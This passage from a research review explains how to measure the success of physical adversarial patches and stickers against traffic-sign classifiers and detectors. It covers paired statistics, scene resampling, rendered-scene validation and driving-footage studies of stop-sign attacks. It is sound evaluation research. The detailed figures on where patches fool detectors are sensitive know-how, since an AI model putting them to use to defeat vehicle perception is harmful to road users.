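test statistic = (55 − 10)² ÷ (55 + 10) = 31.2

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the perturbation had no effect, a split as uneven as 55 to 10 would occur less than once in ten million tests. The attack gain is 22.5 points, with a 95% interval from about 15 to 30.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. If the tester had compared 200 clean photographs with 200 unrelated perturbed ones, the same error rates would have given a margin of 9.3 points instead of 7.3. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons of language models for the same reason. When two models tend to get the same questions wrong, the difficulty of the questions largely cancels out.

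An exact version of the test is safer when there are few broken and rescued pairs. For example, LISA-CNN output the target label at all 15 positions for the art stickers and at 10 for the graffiti stickers, so their results differed at five positions, all in favour of the art stickers. If the designs were equally good, five differences would all favour the same design about 6% of the time, as often as five coin tosses all land the same way. The difference between 100% and 66.67% is therefore not significant at the 5% level.

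McNemar's test assumes the pairs are independent, so it suits an experiment with one pair from each separately built scene. If the 200 pairs came from 20 scenes with ten pairs each, and the differences within a scene had a correlation of 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 36 independent pairs. The result would still be significant, but chance alone would produce a result this strong about once in 60 experiments. The test also doesn't show whether the effect depends on lighting, distance or viewpoint.

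### Resampling by scene

When each scene has several frames, a tester can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole scenes, a version of the method called the bootstrap:

1. List the scenes, keeping all the clean, control and perturbed frames from each scene together.
2. Draw the same number of scenes at random from the list, allowing repeats.
3. Calculate the score for this new set.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

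Resampling scenes works for the attack gain, the conditional success rate or a weighted average. If the test has a fixed set of conditions with several scenes each, the tester should resample scenes separately within each condition so that each condition's weight doesn't change. If several scenes share a print, the tester should resample prints instead and keep all the scenes for each print together.

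*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of their individual paraphrases for the same reason. It cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A standard error is roughly half the margin of a 95% interval. Miller measured the problem on reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. On another, it increased the standard error by only 10%, so testers have to measure the correlation in their own data.

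Resampling can't make up for having too few scenes. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small tests, both bootstrap intervals and intervals from the standard formula for grouped data were too narrow. A Bayesian model that included the grouping did much better. With only ten scenes, publishing the result for each scene is more informative than relying on a resampled interval.

None of these methods is new. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, handles paired and grouped results, and according to its documentation, every routine in it is decades old.

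### A model with both the perturbation and the conditions

Logistic regression can estimate the effects of the perturbation and the conditions together, along with their interaction. It models the odds of an error. For a test in bright and dim light, a suitable model is:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁P + β₂D + β₃PD + u + vP

Here p is the chance that the classifier gets a photograph wrong. P is 1 if the perturbation is present and 0 if not, and D is 1 in dim light and 0 in bright light. The error rates in the 200-pair example give these coefficients, leaving out u and v for now:

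| Coefficient | Value | As a multiplier | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₀ | −2.94 | 0.053 | The odds of an error on the clean sign in bright light (5 wrong to 95 right) |
| β₁ | 2.10 | 8.1 | In bright light, the stickers multiply the odds of an error by 8.1 |
| β₂ | 2.94 | 19 | Dim light multiplies the odds of an error on the clean sign by 19 |
| β₃ | −1.25 | 0.29 | In dim light, the stickers' multiplier is only 0.29 times as large, or 2.3 |

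Because the model includes an interaction, β₁ is the effect of the stickers in bright light (D = 0), not their overall effect. If the tester had coded dim light as 0 instead, the same data would have given a β₁ of 0.85.

The terms u and v are random effects. Each object has its own value of u, because some signs are harder to recognise than others. Each print has its own value of v, which applies only when the perturbation is present. The model treats the objects and prints as samples from larger groups and estimates how much each group varies. With these terms included, β₁ is the effect for a typical object and print. If there are several frames per scene, the model also needs a random effect for the scene.

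Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes how military testers use random effects to allow for differences between days, so that the results apply beyond the few days of testing. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the guidance behind NIST's summary, uses random effects to estimate how much of the variation in language models' test results comes from differences between questions.

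A random effect is useful only if the test repeats the thing it describes. With one print, the model can't separate that print's quirks from the effect of the design, so the estimate of β₁ includes both. With two or three prints, the model can estimate how much prints vary, but only very roughly.

The full model can also fail on small tests. LISA-CNN never misclassified the clean stop sign, so its odds of an error were zero and β₀ has no finite estimate. A Bayesian model with mild assumptions about plausible values avoids this, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published a framework of this kind for evaluations with several levels of grouping. Dropping terms until the software gives an answer is riskier. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of explanations written by language models, describes including an interaction "where convergence allows" (where the software can find a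 stable estimate). A tester who omits the interaction for this reason should report that, because the simpler model assumes that the perturbation multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor under all conditions.

### What a non-significant interaction shows

In the 200-pair example, the attack gain is 25 points in bright light and 20 in dim light. The difference (dim minus bright) is −5 points, with a 95% interval from about −19 to +10. It isn't significant, but the tester can't conclude that light has no effect on the gain, because the data are almost as consistent with a much smaller gain in dim light as with no difference.

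The same error rates do give a significant interaction on the odds scale. If all the photographs were independent, the 95% interval for the multiplier of 0.29 would run from 0.09 to 0.91, which excludes 1. Researchers therefore have to name the scale when they report whether an interaction is significant.

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero compared patches in the centre with patches to the right and took the large overlap between the intervals as a sign that performance was probably equal. They used 68% intervals, which miss the true value about one time in three. Pairing the scenes by bulb and distance puts the best patch's score 9 points lower on the right than in the centre, with a 95% interval from 49 points lower to 31 points higher. That interval is too wide to support the claim that placement made no difference.

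To show that light hardly matters, a tester needs an equivalence test, which means deciding in advance what difference would be too small to matter, such as 5 points, and then checking whether the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets its limits in advance. In the 200-pair example, reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 840 independent pairs in each kind of light, and even then the interval would fit within the limits only if the estimated difference were close to zero. A tester who has fewer pairs and finds no significant difference can still report no evidence of a difference, which is a weaker claim than equal performance. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses this wording for four language models that did not differ significantly from a baseline model.

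### Choosing the best result afterwards

Suppose a team prints ten patches that all have a true success rate of 50%, and tests each in 15 independent cells. On average, the best of the ten will score about 70%. If the team reports only that patch, it overstates the success rate by about 20 points, even if it recorded every result correctly. Testing the best patch again on new photographs removes this bias, as does retesting a cell that appears to be the worst.

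Choosing frames after seeing the results has a similar effect. If a classifier misreads a clean sign in 5% of frames at random, it will misread at least one frame in about 40% of ten-frame clips. A tester who counts a clip as a success if any frame is misread needs to apply the same rule to clips of the clean sign.

Selection causes no such problem if it happens before the outcome is known and the report describes it. Kurakin and colleagues selected pictures that were confidently mislabelled, and explained that results on this set measure how often an attacker succeeds when free to choose the picture. They also ran experiments without this selection. They selected the pictures before photographing the prints, so the photographs were new data.

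Running many significance tests is another form of selection. If a perturbation has no effect and each of 36 cells is tested at the 5% level, nearly two cells will on average be significant by chance. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrects its main tests for multiple comparisons and labels the rest as exploratory. In a sticker test, the main tests might cover the overall gain and its interaction with light, while results for individual cells would be leads for further testing.

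### Planning the number of scenes

To plan a test, the tester first decides on the smallest attack gain worth detecting, based on what would matter in use. Miller gives a formula for comparing two language models. Applied to matched pairs, with an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level, it becomes:

pairs needed = 7.85 × (share broken + share rescued − gain²) ÷ gain²

| Smallest gain worth detecting | Assumed shares broken and rescued | Independent pairs needed |
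|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 25% and 5% | about 50 |
| 10 points | 15% and 5% | about 150 |
| 5 points | 12.5% and 7.5% | about 620 |

A pilot can supply rough values for the shares, but the gain it measures is a poor choice for the smallest gain worth detecting. If the pilot happens to overestimate the gain, the full test will be too small.

If pairs from the same scene are correlated, the tester needs more pairs. With a correlation of 0.5 and a target of 10 points, the tester could use about 150 scenes with one pair each, 90 with five each, or 76 with 50 each. The last option takes around 3,800 pairs but only 14 fewer scenes than the second, so a few pairs per scene are usually enough.

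Interactions take more data to detect than overall effects of the same size. Detecting a 10-point difference between the gains in bright and dim light takes about four times as many pairs as detecting an overall gain of 10 points, because each gain is estimated from only half the data and the uncertainties of both add to the uncertainty of their difference.

The 36-cell test described earlier, with five photographs of each version per cell, has 180 matched pairs. If pairs from the same cell have a correlation of 0.5, the 180 pairs give about as much information as 60 independent ones. Assuming that 30% of the pairs are broken or rescued, the test can detect an overall gain of about 19 points, but only for the sign and print it used.

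## Can rendered scenes replace repeated photography?

When a tester photographs a matched pair, the light may change while they attach the sticker to the sign. A renderer, software that computes a picture from a description of a scene and a camera, can draw the sign clean, with a sticker or with a control patch, with exactly the same camera position and light. It can also draw thousands of views without anyone moving a camera.

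Repeated renders of a scene are identical unless the tester adds noise, so random failures can't make an ineffective patch look effective. If a classifier recognises the clean render and mislabels the patched one, the patch caused the error in that rendered scene. Whether it would cause the same error in a photograph depends on how closely the render imitates one. For example, a renderer that keeps distant patches too sharp may overstate their effect in every distant view, and rendering more views won't reveal the mistake.

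| Approach | What comes from the real world | What the tester can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat patch pasted into a picture | The object and background | The patch's size, rotation, position and brightness | The patch may not fit the surface or the light |
| Dataset of photographed patches | Everything | Nothing after the photograph | Often no clean photograph of the same view |
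| Patches inserted into street photographs | The sign, its light and background | The patch | One view of each sign |
| Driving simulator | Usually nothing | Camera, weather, light and traffic | The scene may not resemble any real place |
| Reconstruction of a real scene | The scene at the time of capture | Camera position and lens | Errors in the reconstruction, and usually fixed light |

### Pasting a flat patch into a picture

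The easiest method is to rotate, resize and brighten a digital patch and paste it into an image file. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested how well such digital changes imitate physical ones. They set up an indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a tennis racket and other objects, added a printed patch designed to suppress detections, and ran the YOLOv3 object detector on photographs of the scene. They changed one physical condition at a time, then made the corresponding change digitally.

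| Condition | Printed patch | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Larger patches suppressed more detections | The same trend, with a stronger effect |
| Rotation | Worked when tilted up to about 40°, but not when turned more than 20° in its own plane | Much the same limits, with a stronger effect |
| Brightness | Failed once parts of the picture became pure white | Worked at every brightness |
| Hue of the light | Failed under blue to purple light | Slight disturbances, at different hues |

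The printed and digital patches gave fairly similar results under changes in size and rotation, which follow simple geometry, but much less similar results under changes in light. Under one coloured lamp, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40 with the printed patch and 0.14 with the closest digital imitation, so the digital patch appeared to do far more harm. Schack and colleagues call this a 64% discrepancy. They had trained a small neural network to find the best match, but changing the file's colours still couldn't reproduce the lamp's effect.

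The experiments used a fixed exposure time, so brighter light could overexpose the picture. Automatic exposure might have kept the patch working in brighter light. The experiments also used one static scene and ordinary printer paper, so the gap could be quite different in other setups.

### Photographs of printed patches

Using real photographs avoids having to simulate lighting. For *APRICOT*, 20 volunteers used their phones to photograph 60 printed patches in public places. Each patch was about 25 centimetres across and was meant to make a detector report an object that wasn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase.

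The researchers also pasted the same patches into image files. The table shows how often each detector reported the target object when tested on patches made for that detector.

| Detector | Pasted, all sizes | Photographed, all sizes | Pasted, small patches only | Photographed, small patches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 5% | 1% |

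The columns for all sizes compare larger pasted patches with smaller photographed ones, which accounts for much of why printing and photographing seem to destroy most of the patches' effect. The pasted patches covered 5% to 25% of the picture, while the photographed ones generally covered about 2%. About a third of the pasted patches and 94% of the photographed ones were "small", meaning they covered under 10% of the picture. Among small patches, most of the gap disappears, and for Faster R-CNN it reverses.

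A gap remains when any wrong detection counts. For small patches, Faster R-CNN's rate was 80% for pasted patches and 41% for photographed ones. The sizes match only roughly, however, because even the small pasted patches covered at least 5% of the picture.

The photographs give little information about particular capture conditions. Nobody measured the angle when taking them, so annotators judged it later from the pictures. They put only 1.5% of the photographs, or about 15 spread over many patches, beyond 45 degrees.

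The dataset also has no photographs of the same views without the patches. The dataset's paper suggests pairing it with ordinary pictures from COCO, the collection on which the detectors were trained, but those show other places. Detectors often labelled square patches "kite" and round ones "doughnut", so a plain coloured card might have produced some of the same errors. Photographing such a card in each place would have shown how many.

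### Patches inserted into real street scenes

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, keep the real street but draw the patch. Their benchmark covers 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs. For each sign, software finds reference points on its outline and uses them to bend the patch to the sign's angle. It then adjusts the patch to the light:

relit patch = α × patch + β

Here β is the brightness of the sign's darker areas, and α is how much brighter its lighter areas are. Suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a shaded sign's darker areas are at 0.1 and its lighter areas at 0.4. Then α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, so a white part of the patch becomes 0.4 and a black part 0.1.

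To check the method, the researchers photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, which gave 44 pairs. They drew the patch onto each clean photograph and compared the result with the photograph of the printed patch. They scored the position of the corners and the colour of the pixels, which is a good test of appearance. But a small colour error can affect a detector a lot or hardly at all, so the scores don't measure how often a drawn patch and a printed one produce the same detection.

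They also compared their benchmark with a simpler one that places a standard drawing of each sign on a random background. The table gives results for a patch 10 inches square. An attack succeeds if the detector finds the clean sign but misses or mislabels the patched one.

| Detector | Clean signs missed, drawings | Clean signs missed, street photographs | Patch success, drawings | Patch success, street photographs |
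|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 19.8% | 20.2% | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 17.0% | 17.1% | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 12.7% | 12.8% | 56.9% | 28.0% |

The detectors missed almost the same share of clean signs in both benchmarks, but the patches seemed about twice as effective on the drawings as on the street photographs, so checking a simulation only on clean objects is not enough. The researchers computed separate patches for each benchmark, which may explain part of the gap. The sign types that were easiest to attack as drawings weren't consistently the easiest in the photographs.

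Lighting again mattered more than geometry. When Hingun and colleagues left out the relighting step, the attack success rate rose by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. A patch that stays bright on a shaded sign is apparently much more harmful than one that darkens with the sign.

This method gives an exact matched pair for each sign, because the clean and patched photographs differ only in the patch. A tester could insert a grey control patch just as easily. But the tester can't move the camera, so comparing near and far signs also means comparing different signs on different streets.

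### Driving simulators

A simulator lets the tester move the camera and change the weather and light while everything else stays the same. Several groups have built tests like this on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. But someone has to model every road, sign and surface by hand, and the result may not match any particular place.

Putting the patch inside the simulated world is difficult. According to *ALLUDE* (2026), researchers often reserve a plain coloured area, like a green screen, and add the patch after the simulator has drawn the scene. The patch then doesn't respond to the scene's lighting, so the simulator loses one of its main advantages over a flat patch. *UNDREAM* (2025) points out that patches made outside a simulator can also change appearance and lose much of their effect when placed inside it.

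Newer tools compute the patch within the simulated scene. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Based Cargo Occupancy Estimation via Differentiable 3D Simulation* (2025) uses 5,910 rendered scenes of cargo trailers to compare this approach with flat patches and to study the effects of lighting and geometry. The scenes are realistic because the renderer simulates how light falls on surfaces, but only photographs could confirm that a camera would give the same results.

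*3DB* (2021), an older study, compared individual renders with matching photographs, but only for unaltered objects. It modelled a real room and rendered household objects in it. For each object, the researchers chose five views that a ResNet-18 classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They then recreated and photographed these views in the real room, using a phone app to line up the object. The classifier was right on both images or wrong on both in 85% of cases.

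Guessing would give about 50% agreement, so the renders were informative, but a disagreement of 15% on clean objects is large if a tester wants to measure an attack gain of 5 or 10 points. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose reflections are hard to model.

A recent attempt to confirm simulated results for adversarial patterns was inconclusive. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed vehicle decals to fool models that analyse images taken from above, including detectors and models that label every pixel. They measured the colours their printer could produce, used only those, and removed detail too fine to see from the air. They compared the decals with controls of the same size and found that simply having an object on the vehicle explained much of the decals' raw success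 against detectors.

The simulated success rate was 12.1%. Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect with printed decals, but their data were consistent with a true rate of up to 13.3%, so the simulation may have been right or the decals may not have worked at all. Confirming a low rate takes many photographs, because a patch that works 12.1% of the time would fail in all of 21 independent photographs about 7% of the time.

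### Rebuilding a real scene

*AdvScene* reconstructs a clean, real scene from photographs so that it can be rendered from positions where nobody took a photograph. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many soft, partly transparent coloured blobs. Software adjusts the blobs' positions, shapes, colours and opacity until images rendered from them match the photographs.

*AdvScene* then adds the patch. It first uses an existing attack method to compute the patch for one picture of the scene, the anchor view. Many arrangements of blobs would look right from that view, but some would leave the patch floating in front of the sign, so that it appears in the wrong place from the side. *AdvScene* therefore recolours the blobs already on the object, adds new ones for fine detail, and keeps the new ones close to the surface. It also checks other views to confirm that nothing outside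 the patch has changed. Without the new blobs, the average error inside the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333.

The software then moves the camera while the patch stays fixed. The aim is to map the operational envelope, the conditions under which the patch succeeds.

The researchers tested the method on seven real scenes, each with a single target object. The objects were three road signs (stop, slow and speed limit), a book, a binder, a laptop and an envelope. For each scene, they computed a targeted patch for a vision transformer classifier, printed it and attached it to the object. They took about 305 photographs per scene from different positions, estimated the camera position for each one, and rendered the reconstructed scene from the same position. For comparison, they also pasted a flat patch, adjusted for the viewpoint, into the clean renders.

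| Distance | Angle | Success in photographs | Success in *AdvScene* renders | Success with a flat patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
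| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All photographs | | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

At distances up to 3 metres, the renders came within about 5 points of the photographs in every group. The flat pasted patch was much less reliable. At steep angles within a metre, it gave an attack success rate of 60%, while the printed patch almost never worked. A pasted patch can still look nearly frontal when the camera moves to the side, but a printed one does not.

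Beyond 3 metres, the *AdvScene* renders overstated success by 17 points from nearly head-on and by 15 at moderate angles. *AdvScene* suggests that errors in the reconstruction or the estimated camera position matter more when the object covers few pixels. At this distance, the flat patch understated success by a slightly smaller margin.

These errors affect some uses much more than others. For the camera described earlier that sees 90% of objects from beyond 3 metres, the photographs give a success rate of 26% and the renders about 41%.

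### What does 99.30% consistency mean?

*AdvScene* reports an overall consistency of 99.30% with the photographs, using this formula:

consistency = 100% − |success rate in renders − success rate in photographs|

The overall rates are 45.96% and 45.26%, a difference of 0.70 points, but errors in opposite directions cancel in these averages. Rendered success rates were too low in some groups and too high in others, by as much as 17 points. With the eight groups weighted equally, the typical error was about 6 points for *AdvScene* and 19 for the flat patch. The flat patch's overall consistency was 93.54%, despite an error of 60 points in one group. The overall figures therefore make both methods look more accurate than they are, especially the flat patch.

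Errors can also cancel within a group. If the printed patch succeeded in 45 of 100 views and the rendered patch in 46, consistency would be 99% whether the successes occurred in almost exactly the same views or in completely different ones. At *AdvScene*'s overall success rates, the photograph and the render would have the same outcome in only about half of the views if their successes were unrelated.

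*AdvScene* doesn't report how often a photograph and its matching render gave the same result, the kind of figure *3DB* gives for clean objects. The *AdvScene* researchers rendered a match for every photograph, so they could calculate it from their existing pictures. At steep angles within a metre, the near-zero rates imply almost perfect agreement. At steep angles from 1 to 3 metres, the published rates are consistent with agreement anywhere from 29% to 95%.

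Each group in the table can mix several scenes, and uneven mixing could also explain why, from 1 to 3 metres, the patches worked better at steep angles (66.89%) than at moderate ones (48.96%), even though a steep angle makes a patch look narrower. Suppose that one scene's patch succeeds 90% of the time and another's 30%, whatever the angle. If the first scene supplies 60% of the steep views and 30% of the moderate ones, and the second supplies the rest, the success rates will be 66% and 48% even though angle has no effect.

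This may not be what happened, but readers can't check because *AdvScene* doesn't give the number of photographs from each scene in each group. The renders show the same reversal, with 61.63% and 53.40%, but they come from the same mixture of scenes and positions, so they can't settle the question. A full grid of renders from a single scene would help.

The validation also covers only seven scenes, each with its own patch, so a close match between the overall averages could be partly luck, no matter how many photographs were taken.

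### How much of the envelope do the renders cover?

For the main study, the researchers rendered clean and patched views of 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of pictures taken around everyday objects, and 28 scenes with traffic signs from Waymo's driving data. They varied nine features of the camera:

- its orientation (yaw, pitch and roll)
- its position relative to the object (azimuth, elevation and distance)
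- its lens and framing (focal length, horizontal shift and vertical shift)

Each variable had 91 values, with three noisy versions of each, giving 9 × 91 × 3 = 2,457 views per scene. These views trace nine lines through the anchor view and leave the space between them almost empty, so they wouldn't reveal an interaction such as the one between distance and angle in the photographs. Crossing all nine variables at five values each would take nearly two million views per scene, but crossing distance with azimuth at 20 values each would take 400.

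The patch's success rate was usually highest near the anchor view and fell as the camera moved away. Rolling the camera made little difference, because it turns the patch without making it smaller or narrower. Zooming in helped up to a point. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at long distances and steep angles. In the driving scenes, the range of views where the patch worked was lopsided, because a car passes a sign on one side. This range also differed between the two detectors tested, even for the same camera movements.

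Targeted patches computed for an object (such as a book) in one scene hardly worked on the same kind of object in other scenes, where the success rate fell close to the rate with no patch. Testing thousands of views of one scene is therefore a poor substitute for testing more scenes.

The validation supports some of these results better than others. It used a targeted attack on one classifier, while the driving study used attacks that make detectors miss a sign and reported the attack gain. That gain depends partly on how often the detector misses the clean sign, but the validation didn't compare clean failures in photographs and renders. The researchers say they focus on near and medium distances, where the match was best. But a car usually detects a sign from more than 3 metres away, and they give distances in the driving scenes only as multiples of the anchor distance.

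*AdvScene* acknowledges that the nine variables leave out lighting, shadows, weather, motion blur, surface reflections and printing flaws. In a standard reconstruction, colours can change with the camera's position, but the lighting stays as it was when the scene was captured, so the reconstruction can't show whether a sticker that works at noon also works at dusk. Both the coloured-lamp experiment and the relighting test on street signs suggest that leaving out lighting could change the results considerably.

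A reconstruction that separates an object's surface from the light falling on it can be rendered under different lighting. *R-PGA* (2026) uses a relightable form of Gaussian splatting to design adversarial camouflage. A tester could use the same technique to measure a fixed patch, but would first need to compare the renders with matched photographs under several kinds of light, because good agreement under the original light wouldn't show that the renders are accurate under the others.

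### How many photographs could renders save?

Renders don't have to be perfect to reduce the number of photographs. A tester can render every view of interest, photograph a random sample of them, and use the sample to correct the rendered rate:

estimated real success rate = rendered rate in all views + (photographed rate − rendered rate in the sample)

If the renders overstate success by 15 points in the sample, the correction subtracts 15 points from the overall figure. The precision of the result depends on how often the photograph and render of the same view disagree. The table shows how many photographs, combined with renders, would give the same precision as 100 photographs alone. It assumes that the success rate is near 50%, that the average error of the renders is small, and that the sampled views are independent.

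| Share of views in which photograph and render agree | Photographs needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | about 20 |
| 85% | about 60 |
| 75% | about 100 |
| 50% | about 200 |

With 85% agreement, as in the *3DB* test, renders would reduce the number of photographs needed by about 40%. At 75% they would not reduce it at all, and below that this simple correction would be less precise than ignoring the renders. We can't tell from the published averages in *AdvScene* which row applies to it.

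How well renders agree with photographs will also vary between conditions, so most photographs should be taken where the renders are least reliable. For *AdvScene*, this is at distances beyond 3 metres or under lighting different from that in the original capture.

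## Do laboratory results hold for moving cameras and complete systems?

A photograph taken from a tripod gives a classifier one sharp, carefully cropped view of a sign. A moving car's camera records the sign dozens of times, and software has to find and crop it. The car then usually acts on a series of predictions rather than just one.

### What a moving camera changes

Motion blur grows quickly as a car approaches a roadside sign. If the camera faces straight ahead:

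blur in pixels = focal length in pixels × sideways distance × speed × exposure time ÷ (distance ahead)²

If a car is doing 30 miles an hour and its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an exposure of 1/100 of a second blurs a sign 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side by 4 pixels. At dusk the camera might need 1/30 of a second, which would blur the sign by 13 pixels. A 10-centimetre sticker on the sign is only 10 pixels wide at that distance, so the longer exposure would wipe out most of its pattern.

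Automatic exposure also takes time to adjust. When a car leaves a tunnel or turns towards the sun, a sign can be too pale in one frame and too dark a few frames later.

In a complete system, a detector often crops the image, less precisely than a person would. A box of the right size can be off by a third of the sign's width and still pass the half-overlap test that Liang and colleagues used. This imprecision matters because the stop-sign stickers produced their target label less often when Eykholt and colleagues cropped the pictures partly at random.

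### The 2017 dispute over stop signs

Lu and colleagues claimed there was no need to worry, partly because of a driving test. They attached printed stop signs, some clean and some perturbed, to a real one and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The YOLO detector processed two frames a second and rarely got a perturbed sign wrong. On one approach it labelled the sign "sports ball" in two frames and was right in the others. They attributed the two mistakes to low resolution and ordinary detector error.

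They argued that a perturbation works only at certain distances and angles, while a car passes through many, so a majority vote over recent frames would correct the occasional mistake.

But Lu and colleagues made their perturbations with methods designed for image files, which do nothing to keep a perturbation effective when the view changes. They also acknowledge that their attack on the detector wasted effort on irrelevant outputs, and that the camera was never close enough to the sign to pick up the perturbation. The drive therefore shows that these patterns failed under road conditions, but not how the detector would handle a pattern that remained effective under them.

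*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* recounts that OpenAI replied with a picture of a cat that a classifier mislabelled at many sizes and orientations. Eykholt's group made stickered stop signs that fooled classifiers from many positions and from a moving car. Both results answered the objection about distance and angle, but neither involved a detector.

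In October 2017, Lu's group ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the Eykholt group's own videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as the real ones. The paper gives no detection rates because Lu's group considered the effects too strong to need significance testing. The classifier had failed on the same signs in the same kind of footage, so bad printing or poor light is unlikely to explain why the detectors succeeded.

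Lu's group suggested several other explanations. Eykholt's group had cropped each sign closely and resized it, which removes much of the effect of distance and angle. Their classifiers used images of 32 by 32 pixels, while each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64. A detector's boxes also shift around the sign and include some of the background. Lu's group didn't test these explanations separately, so we don't know which mattered most.

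The paper claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical pattern. By December both sides had done so. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) showed stickers that made YOLOv2 miss or mislabel a stop sign until the camera was close. It did not report frame counts or results for a sign without stickers.

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), three of the four sceptics, published the other result in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They computed three patterns for Faster R-CNN, each covering a whole stop sign, then printed them and filmed them while driving past. Two of the patterns worked only occasionally. The table combines the published counts for the third and most extreme pattern, with a clean sign for comparison.

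| Background and distance | Patterned sign found | Clean sign found |
|---|---|---|
| Trees, far | 0 of 34 frames | 28 of 34 |
| Trees, medium | 5 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Trees, near | 8 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Sky, far | 14 of 55 | 20 of 51 |
| Sky, medium | 3 of 26 | 15 of 26 |
| Sky, near | 48 of 51 | 45 of 51 |

Against trees, the detector found the patterned sign in 17% of frames and the clean one in 92%, an attack gain of 75 percentage points. Against the sky, it found the patterned sign in 49% and the clean one in 62%, a gain of 13 points. Filming only against trees would therefore have suggested a much stronger attack than filming only against the sky.

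The comparison also slightly understates the pattern's effect. The clean sign was 20 inches across and the patterned one 30, so the clean sign was harder to detect at any given distance. That may be why the detector found the sign with one of the two weaker patterns in 65% of frames and the clean sign beside it in only 58%. A clean sign of the same size would have given a proper baseline.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) reported raw attack success rates, measured frame by frame at distances up to 30 feet. YOLOv2 failed to recognise a sign covered by their poster in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. For stickers, the figures were 85% and 63.5%. The poster also made Faster R-CNN, which they hadn't designed it for, miss the sign in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors. Eykholt and colleagues left moving vehicles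 as an open question.

Lu's group was right about the signs it tested in 2017, but its results didn't apply to patterns designed for detectors. The December papers gave more support to one part of its argument, since in both of them the detector tended to find the sign again at close range. Whether that is soon enough depends on the car's braking distance and how it combines camera frames.

### Voting over frames

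Suppose a car takes the majority label from 11 frames, and the classifier misreads each frame with probability p, independently of the others. The vote is wrong if at least 6 frames are wrong:

chance of a wrong vote = Σ C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11

C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 11. The table compares this with two other cases. In one, the 11 frames are either all correct or all wrong. In the other, the car needs only one correct frame, so it makes a mistake only if all 11 are wrong.

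| Frames misread | Majority vote, independent frames | Majority vote, frames fail together | One correct frame is enough, independent frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 40% | 0.004% |
| 60% | 75% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 90% | 31% |

Voting across frames helps when the classifier gets most of them right and makes things worse when it gets most of them wrong, but it changes nothing if all the frames fail together. Errors in real frames are neither fully independent nor fully shared, because neighbouring frames look alike.

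The same 20-point rise in misread frames can therefore change the majority vote's error rate by very different amounts. If a sticker raises the share of misread frames from 40% to 60%, the vote's error rate rises from about 25% to about 75%. If it raises the share from 5% to 25%, the vote's error rate rises from almost zero to about 3%.

These figures assume that all the misread frames get the same wrong label, or that the car treats every error alike. If the car picks the most common label, it will usually still choose "stop" when 40% of frames are labelled "stop" and the other 60% are divided among three wrong labels.

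The order of the frames matters too. Lu and colleagues expected the vote to begin with many correctly classified frames, because their perturbations were weaker at a distance. The later patterns worked best at a distance, so the misclassified frames come first and the correctly classified ones may arrive too late for the car to stop.

### From missed frames to missed stops

Ningfei Wang led two studies of how these errors affect a car's behaviour. In the first, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed clean and altered stop signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4, with the sign at the roadside where a driver would see it. They calculated how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges, using at least 400 frames per range.

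They then put these rates into a driving simulator. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames in some range, the simulator randomly discarded 60% of detections in that range. The simulated car also had a tracker, which follows an object from frame to frame, and software that planned the route and controlled the brakes.

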